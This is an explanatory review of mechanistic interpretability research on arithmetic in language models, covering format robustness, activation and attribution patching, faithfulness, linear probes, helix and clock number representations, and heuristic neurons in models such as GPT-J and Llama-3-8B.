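# Mechanistic explanations of arithmetic robustness in large language models

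## What arithmetic robustness is and how circuits are found

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. It acquires any arithmetic ability from its training text, not from programmed rules. Even fairly small models can subtract one three-digit number from another, and they often still can, though not always, when the numbers change or the problem is rewritten as a story. The four competing explanations for this robustness are a general rule for addition, a combination of many partial rules, exposure during training, and the written steps and tools around the network.

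Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

### One subtraction in four formats

Take 226 - 68, which is 158. The surface form of a problem is its format, and this one can appear in at least four:

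| Format | Problem |
|---|---|
| Digits | 226 - 68 = |
| Number words | two hundred twenty-six minus sixty-eight equals |
| Story | A library owns 226 atlases and lends out 68. How many remain? |
| Code | print(226 - 68) |

Accuracy is the share of problems a model gets right. Robustness means staying correct when a problem changes but the required calculation, or at least the rule for solving it, stays the same. For example, writing 226 - 68 in words preserves the calculation, while changing the problem to 431 - 57 preserves only the rule and makes the answer 374.

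A model can be equally accurate in two formats without being robust. If it solves 80 of 100 problems in digits and 80 of the same 100 as stories, it may have missed a different 20 each time. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) therefore compare each problem with an equivalent version and count flips, cases in which a model solves the original but fails the other version. They altered 677 grade-school word problems, changing only the characters' names or the way a number was written ("$5" to "5 dollars"). Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) flipped on 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs.

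Accuracy can differ even more between formats. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits and 36.4% in English words. Digits can also be the harder format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that the small model Llama-3.2-1B solved 21.0% of a set of multiplications when they were written in digits and 73.3% when they were written in Python code.

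*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measures two properties. Robustness, in the paper's narrow sense, means that a model's answer stays the same when a change to the problem preserves the correct result. For example, if a problem with the result 158 is changed to 230 - 72, the model must still answer 158. Sensitivity means that the answer changes when the correct result does, so if thebproblem becomes 226 - 69, the model must answer 157. Robustness in the wider sense defined above requires both, because a model that never changed its answer could pass a test of the narrow sense alone.

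### What the network must do in one pass

Models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A single pass is one run of the network, which produces one token with no written intermediate steps. A model can also write out steps, such as 226 - 60 = 166 and then 166 - 8 = 158, so that later passes can use the text from earlier ones. Most circuit studies of arithmetic examine a single pass, but the flips that Han and colleagues counted come from models that could write out a solution.

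How much of a calculation a model must do in one pass depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 has a token for every whole number up to 999, so it receives 226 - 68 as four tokens (226, the minus sign, 68, the equals sign) and must produce 158 in one pass. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 split numbers into digits, so they receive seven tokens and produce 1, 5 and 8 in three successive passes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that these are different learning problems, even though the subtraction is the same, because training scores a model on each token it emits. Even a digit-by-digit model must account for the borrow in its first pass, since the first digit of 158 is 1 rather than 2 only because 68 is larger than 26.

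How numbers are split into tokens can also cause errors that look like weak arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when commas forced its digits to be grouped from the right. Among the newer models in *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), only Gemini 2.5 Pro gives each digit its own token; the others mostly use groups of up to three digits. Gemini was also the only model that did consistently badly on formatted numbers, though one case is weak evidence about the cause.

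### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. At every token position, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting representation and everything the earlier layers have added.

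Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can copy something about 226 to the position of the equals sign. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern multiplied by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

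At the last position, the network turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. For 226 - 68, the model answers correctly when the token 158 has the highest logit. Because the contributions to the stream add up, researchers can ask how much of that logit comes from a given head, layer or neuron. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers propose carries out a given task.

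### Activation patching

To find the components that matter, researchers interfere with them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use 226 - 68 as their running example and 21 + 17 as a counterfactual prompt, a second problem with a different answer. Activation patching on this pair takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the activity of its components.
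2. Run it on "226 - 68 =" and record the probabilities of 158 and of 38, the answer to the other problem.
3. Run "226 - 68 =" again, but overwrite one component, say an MLP layer at the equals sign, with its stored activity from 21 + 17. Record both probabilities again.

If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the answer. The researchers then repeat this for every component and for many pairs of prompts, and average. Their measure of the effect, with P for a probability before patching and P* for one after it, is

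E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

For example, suppose patching lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first term, which measures the change in 38, is 2, the second is 1, and E is 1.5. Most of the effect comes from a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the probability of an answer that remains very unlikely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the two answers' logits, because components' contributions to logits roughly add up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the counterfactual method could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

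The counterfactual prompt also determines which components patching can find. Replacing 226 - 68 with 21 + 17 changes both numbers and the operator, so patching will find components that depend on any of these. Replacing it with 226 + 68 changes only the operator, so patching would find only the components that depend on the operator. Patching between any of these prompts misses a component that only signals that a number should come next, because it behaves the same way in all of them.

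The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Putting activity from 21 + 17 into the run on 226 - 68 tests whether the original activity was necessary for 158. The reverse patch, from 226 - 68 into the run on 21 + 17, tests whether that activity is sufficient to produce 158. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If the answer depends on both components A and B, disrupting either one ruins it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough on its own, disrupting one has no effect, and restoring one brings the answer back.

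In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) ran the first causal study of this kind on arithmetic, using GPT-J and three other open models of 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. They found that attention carries the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network write the result. In GPT-J, those layers accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the two problems had different answers, but only 4.4% when the answers matched, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18.

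These methods all require access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It may not apply to the strongest commercial systems of late 2026.

### The shortcut: attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component and each prompt. Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so testing every neuron on 100 prompts would take some 46 million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. It uses the gradient, the slope that tells how fast the effect score changes as a component's activity changes:

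effect ≈ (activity in 21 + 17 − activity in 226 - 68) × slope.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on 21 + 17 and 3.0 on 226 − 68, and the slope is −0.2 (these figures are also invented). The estimated effect is (0.5 − 3.0) × −0.2 = 0.5. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so each pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains.

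The estimate treats a curved relationship as a straight line. Where the curve is flat at the starting point, the estimate is too low even for an important component, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes. It can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections in a model and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the exact effects overall. The method is still useful as a filter. Naganna and colleagues use it to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then test those by exact patching and keep the best 200.

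### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its activity to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and the component may never take that value. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activity over many prompts. A third option is to use its activity on another input, which is the same as activation patching.

On 226 - 68, a researcher might ablate a single neuron and watch the logit of 158. To test a whole circuit, one keeps the circuit running and ablates everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains:

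F = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score).

The empty score is the model's score when every component is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues score each problem by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, so a correct answer scores 1. In a made-up example, the full model scores 1.00 on 226 − 68, the fully ablated model scores 0.40, and the circuit alone scores 0.94. Then F = (0.94 − 0.40) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.90. Without subtracting the empty score, a circuit with no components would get F = 0.40 instead of 0.

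Their own circuit in Llama-3-8B scored 0.96 on average across the four operations, which does not mean it got 96% of answers right. On a single problem, a score below 1 means that the circuit ranks another token above the correct one, so the invented circuit with F = 0.90 gets 226 - 68 wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a circuit can score high and still fail to reproduce the model's own mistakes.

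### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. To find where an answer such as 158 first appears, Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on many problems it solves correctly and recorded the residual stream at each layer and position. They then trained a probe at each of these points to pick the answer out of 1,000 candidates. On new problems, the probes succeeded only at the last position, the equals sign, and only from about layer 16 onwards.

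Researchers have also used probes to study how tokenization affects arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, some of which output the sum as one token and others digit by digit. At the equals sign, probes could decode all three digits of the sum in the single-token models, but only the next digit in the digit-by-digit models. The digit-by-digit models wrote the units first, so they didn't have to work out later carries before writing each digit. Models that write numbers in the usual order may well compute more in advance.

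A successful probe shows that the answer is present in the network's activity, but one has to intervene on that activity to find out whether the rest of the network uses the answer.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

Papers on arithmetic often call a computation distributed, meaning spread over many components, and the word covers three quite different findings.

Arithmetic robustness may mean that many neurons each contribute a little to the answer. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons, each of which responds to a partial numerical pattern. One activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. No single heuristic neuron determines the answer to 226 - 68, but their combined effects give 158 the highest logit.

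Robustness may also mean that a model has redundant copies of a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents cases in which researchers ablated one attention layer and another compensated. The compensation was partial, about 70% of the lost contribution according to Heimersheim and Nanda, and the task was factual recall rather than arithmetic. Such redundancy makes a component look less important under ablation than it is when the model runs normally.

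The remaining sense concerns failures that no single-site repair undoes. Han and colleagues took 60 flips per model and copied activity from the solved version of each problem into the failing run, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that in Mistral and Qwen the disturbance spreads through redundant pathways. If so, those pathways carry the error rather than spare copies of the correct computation, since restoring one correct copy should have been enough. The result points to a failure that needs repair in several places at once.

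None of the three amounts to robustness. Redundant copies protect a model against the loss of a component, but rewriting 226 - 68 as a word problem about atlases leaves every component in place and changes the input to all of them, including the backups. A model may therefore survive a good deal of ablation and still change its answer when the wording changes.

### What an explanation of robustness must predict

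Circuit searches are designed to explain correct answers. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both search for circuits using only problems that the model answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt tested. Even a faithful circuit found on digits may therefore explain how the model gets 158 from "226 - 68 =" without explaining how it handles the library word problem.

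An explanation of robustness has to predict, before anyone looks at the answers, which changes to a problem the model will still answer correctly and which will make it fail. Suppose someone proposes that the model gets 158 from the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 and a few hundred others. The model should then still answer 158 when a story or code version of the problem activates those neurons as strongly as the digits do. If a version doesn't, the model should get the answer wrong, and restoring the neurons' activity should bring 158 back. If the model fails on the story version even though those neurons behave just as they did on digits, the explanation has missed whatever the model's robustness depends on.

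## The view that models add by a general rule on circular number representations

Arithmetic robustness would be easy to explain if the network had learned one procedure that adds any two numbers. Changing 47 + 38 to 21 + 64 would then change only the procedure's inputs. In the best-developed proposal for such a procedure, the network represents numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding their angles. This proposal comes from research on networks far smaller than any language model.

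### Networks trained on clock arithmetic

In modular addition, the count starts again once it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained single-layer transformers to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training problems right but still failed on the rest, as one would expect from memorisation. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%.

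The weights showed what had changed. The trained network represents a number a as a point on a circle, with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and 113. To add a and b, the network combines their coordinates by the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

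This gives the point for a + b. Sums above 113 need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a single circle, the right answer barely outscores the next candidate, which scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle lie far apart on others, so only the right answer scores high on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly.

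### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention can do. In a network with its attention held constant, they found a different method, the Pizza.

A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network finds the line closest to the midpoint, which amounts to finding the right slice of the pizza. This step needs only an operation like absolute value, which MLP layers perform easily.

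The Pizza method is weak on numbers at opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's logit formula multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which falls to zero for such pairs. Using several circles largely fixes this, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The Pizza network solved 32.8% of problems with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. Each circle covers pairs on which others fail, so the circles are not redundant.

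Both methods are general rules, and a fully trained network can be highly accurate with either. However, the hardest problems differ between the two methods, so finding circular representations in a model doesn't show how it adds.

### From circles to a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around at 113, and language models learn it from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in three open models. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, because each model reads each of these numbers as a single token. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the sums, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

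Researchers found that GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer contains patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The numbers from 0 to 99 also lie roughly in order of size along one direction. They combined the two findings in a formula that describes a number a by nine values: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T.

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

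A fitted matrix converts these nine values into the model's 4,096 dimensions. A point that moves around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. In this representation, four circles share one line.

The choice of periods was partly a matter of judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the peak at 2 appears when they analyse the numbers 0 to 360 but not when the cut-off is 361. The main evidence for the helix comes from activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations at that number with those the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose.

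For comparison, they did the same with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Nine such directions make a good general-purpose summary of the same size, with no assumption about circles. The table gives the average rise in the logit at the best layer, for addition and five other tasks:

| Task | Actual activity | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
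| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

On addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the actual activity, compared with 73% for PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing all the activity at that point.

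PCA does better on the last three tasks. In the final task the answer is a, so the model only has to reproduce that number, yet the helix still loses about a third of the effect. GPT-J evidently stores some information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture, even if the model makes little use of it in addition.

### 47 + 38 on four circles and a line

A number's position on a circle of period 10 is its remainder after division by 10, and the same goes for the other periods. Adding 47 and 38 therefore means adding remainders:

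| Part of the helix | 47 | 38 | Sum | Answers from 0 to 198 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | all odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 2 | 3 | 5, which wraps to 0 | 0, 5, 10, ... 195 |
| Period 10 | 7 | 8 | 15, which wraps to 5 | 5, 15, 25, ... 195 |
| Period 100 | 47 | 38 | 85 | 85 and 185 |
| Line | 47 | 38 | 85 | numbers near 85 |

On the circle of period 10, each step is 36°, so 47 sits at 7 × 36° = 252° and 38 at 8 × 36° = 288°. Their cosines are −0.309 and 0.309, and both sines are −0.951. By the angle-addition identity, the cosine of the sum is (−0.309 × 0.309) − (−0.951 × −0.951) = −1, and the sine is 0. These values give the point at 180°, five steps round the circle, so the answer ends in 5.

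With perfect precision, the period of 100 would be enough without the three shorter ones, but adjacent numbers are only 3.6° apart on its circle, so a little noise could turn 85 into 84 or 86. Those numbers are 72° away from 85 on the circle of period 5 and on the opposite side of the circle of period 2. The short periods therefore determine the last digit, and the period of 100 gives the approximate value.

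All four periods divide 100, however, so numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle. This matters for sums above 99. For example, 47 + 78 = 125, and 125 has the same remainders as 25 (1, 0, 5 and 25). Only the line separates the two answers, and it can be quite imprecise, because it only has to place the sum closer to 125 than to 25. The models may also have other ways to separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons in GPT-J whose effect on the answer repeats every 200 numbers, which would also distinguish 25 from 125.

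Representing numbers on a line would not be enough for accurate addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to add using the best-fitting line through GPT-J's number representations, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but even slight errors can shift the answer to a neighbouring number. They conjecture that models use circles as a built-in protection against such errors, which would make the circles a direct source of robustness.

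The scheme also implies that the most common errors should be off by 10. Suppose, for illustration, that every circle has equal weight. For 47 + 38, the correct answer 85 then scores 4.00, while 84 and 86 score 1.12. But 75 and 95 score 3.81, because they match 85 on three of the four circles. Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by 10 and 27.9% are too high by 10. A forgotten carry would also turn 85 into 75, but answers that were too low by 10 were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

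### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18, with some help from attention heads, build the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits for the possible answers.

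Few of GPT-J's components take part in addition. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads has 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of those 20 mainly copy the helices for a and b. GPT-J still solves 80% of the problems when all but about 1% of its neurons are held at their average values. Most of the neurons in that 1% respond to a, b or a + b in waves with periods near 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

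At stage 3, Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix for a + b but could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that is supposed to produce it. A Pizza-like method could produce the same helix. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, where the helix for a + b explains less of the activity at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this model combines several methods. Models that tokenize numbers digit by digit would need additional steps to assemble 47 from a 4 and a 7.

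### Adding months in base 10

Newer work has strengthened the case for Llama. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It also represents the 12 months in a circle, but it doesn't use that circle to find the answer, even though that would be the natural method.

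They showed this by patching in both directions between sums and questions about months. When they copied the relevant part of the activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave one of the two predicted numbers in over 60% of the patches from months to sums.

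The addition happens in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons fall into groups that each handle one period. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which fit base 10 rather than a 7-day week or a 12-month year. The researchers could also change the model's answers about months by moving its activity along circles they had fitted on plain sums. They had to make the circular part of the activity ten times its normal size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

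This is the most encouraging result in the field for robustness, because one set of neurons adds whether the question concerns numbers or months. It also shows that a general rule for addition can be intact in a model that gives wrong answers. Among the questions about months that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, patching showed that it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

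### Where the circles come from

Training on sums alone doesn't seem to produce circles reliably. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it solved 99.74% of new ones. They found Fourier features in the model, which are parts of the number representation that repeat with a fixed period. The same network trained from random weights on the same sums reached only 94.44% and had no such features, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

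The comparison is clearer in the smaller GPT-2, which reached 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues started it with the token representations from the ordinary pretrained model and all other weights random, it reached 100% in all five repetitions. Pretraining on general text had produced number representations that made a precise rule easy to learn.

They also tested what the features do by filtering out either the short periods or the long ones:

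| Periods removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (remainders) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |
| Long (rough size) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |

The percentages are the accuracy that remains after each removal. Removing the long periods from the MLP layers tended to make the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the short periods from attention made it miss by less than 6. These errors fit the example of 47 + 38, where short periods determine the last digit and long periods determine the approximate size of the sum.

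The two studies agree on the representation but differ on which components perform the addition. In GPT-2-XL, attention contributes most to the remainders, whereas in GPT-J the MLP layers compute the whole sum. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that a peak at some period doesn't guarantee that a network can use it, so the filtering and patching results are stronger evidence than the peaks.

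### One group of neurons for each digit

A general rule could also work digit by digit, as people do on paper. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, for example neurons that respond to problems with 7 + 1 in the units. They found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the Llama and OLMo models, this separation can't come from receiving the digits separately, because a number like 347 is a single token.

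The researchers tested these groups of neurons by replacing their activity on one sum with their activity on another. Llama 3 8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. When the researchers gave its units neurons their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, it answered 573, so only the last digit changed. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so the chosen neurons account for less of what the larger model does.

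In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a typical layer belong to one of these groups, so the computation is distributed across many small contributions. Addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons, with an overlap of 9% to 20% among the top 100 at each position. One rule for addition would therefore not automatically make a model robust on subtraction.

The finding is consistent with a circle of period 10, which represents the units digit, but it doesn't require circles. The main experiments also excluded every sum with a carry, and carrying makes the digits depend on one another. Without the carry, 47 + 38 would give 75. Baeumel and colleagues report from a further experiment on Llama 3 8B that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

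### Small transformers that learn to carry

Long carries are the hardest test of a digit-by-digit rule. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers, 5 and 8. The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) handled simple carries but failed when one carry caused another.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, overcame this with slightly deeper networks. They trained 46 small models on problems of 5 to 15 digits, and 29 of them made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible problems, far too many for a network of about 10 million parameters to memorise.

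The rule they found sorts each pair of digits into one of three cases. A pair that adds up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and a pair that adds up to 10 or more always does. A pair that adds up to 9 is uncertain, because it produces a carry only if it receives one. In 555 + 448, the tens and the hundreds both add up to 9. The units add up to 13, so they produce a carry into the tens, which produces a carry into the hundreds and then one into the thousands. The model can work all this out before it writes the first digit.

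All 27 accurate models that did addition, whether or not they also did subtraction, contained the components this rule requires, though in different places. In one of them, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 94% of the model's accuracy, whereas keeping a random set of 48 preserved none.

So a transformer can learn a nearly exact general rule for addition without representing numbers on circles. This does not show that language models learn such a rule from ordinary text, because these networks were trained only on arithmetic, and 60% of their training problems were hard cases that are rare among random sums. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings transfer to large commercial models.

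### Are precise numbers enough?

If a model adds by a general rule on circles, its accuracy should depend on how precisely it places numbers on them. It should add any two well-placed numbers correctly, and most of its errors should involve badly placed ones.

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues used a probe built on sines and cosines to read the values of the numbers 0 to 999 from their embeddings, the fixed vectors with which the residual stream starts at each token. They trained the probe on most of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It was almost always right for nearly all the models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and it was more accurate than probes that assumed a linear or binary code. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999.

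They then counted how many of each model's addition errors involved a number that the probe misread:

| Model | Additions wrong | Errors that involve a misread number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.2% |

These shares are informative only when compared with how often misread numbers appear in the problems, which can be calculated for Llama 3 1B. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only one of the four misread numbers that could appear. It appears in about 0.4% of the possible pairs but in 4.6% of the errors, more than ten times the base rate. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 could all appear, and they occur in about 0.6% of pairs but only 0.39% of the errors. The expected link between misread numbers and errors therefore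 appears only in addition.

Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers in Llama 3 1B until the probe read them correctly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions with one of these numbers as an input or as the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. Imprecise embeddings therefore cause some errors, but about three-quarters of the errors in those additions remained, and the experiment covered only four numbers in one small model.

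Precise number representations are also not sufficient for correct addition. In Llama 3 1B, the probe read both numbers correctly in more than 95% of the addition errors. These errors may well arise later, when the model turns a correct sum into an answer, as they appear to do in the questions about months. The model could then still be adding by a general rule, but the precision of its number representations would not predict which problems it solves.

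OLMo 2 32B is the exception in the other direction. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe performs poorly on them, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo models. Circular embeddings are thus not necessary for accurate addition. The model could still form circles in its early layers, as the helix in GPT-J fits much better after the first layer. Patching experiments on the later layers of OLMo 2 32B would show whether it does. If there were no circles there either, the model would have to add in some other way, perhaps by combining partial patterns, as Nikankin and colleagues propose for the heuristic neurons of Llama-3-8B.

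## The view that models combine many partial rules

A model could be good at arithmetic without having a general procedure for adding or subtracting. Nikankin and colleagues propose that language models combine thousands of partial rules, each of which only narrows down the answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics" (rules of thumb) and place it between a true algorithm and a memorised table of answers. If they are right, a model that solves 226 - 68 will also solve 431 - 57 as long as enough of its rules cover the new problem, so robustness depends on that coverage.

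### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B on bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Activation patching on 100 problems per operator showed that very few attention heads matter. In Llama-3-8B, six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, with a faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 0.90.

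Three of these heads are used for all four operators. One copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. Performance didn't change when the researchers stopped information from reaching those three positions before the heads copied from them. Each head therefore copies information about only one token, and the network has not yet related 226 to 68.

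The heads copy more than the number itself, because neurons in the first MLP layer have already added some of its properties to the residual stream. One of these neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

The calculation takes place at the equals sign, in MLP layers from about layer 16 onwards. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons there one at a time and ranked them by their effect. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 with complete MLP layers. It stayed high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and held the rest at their averages. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. On average, two operators share 54% of the neurons that appear in either operator's set.

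### How the researchers sorted the neurons

A neuron's input weights determine which problems activate it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. To study the inputs, the researchers recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. To study the outputs, they converted what the neuron adds directly into scores for tokens, a technique called the logit lens. They then defined five types of rule from the patterns they saw:

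| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | Differences from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions with the answer 0 |
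| Multi-result | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Quotients of 4, 5 or 7 |

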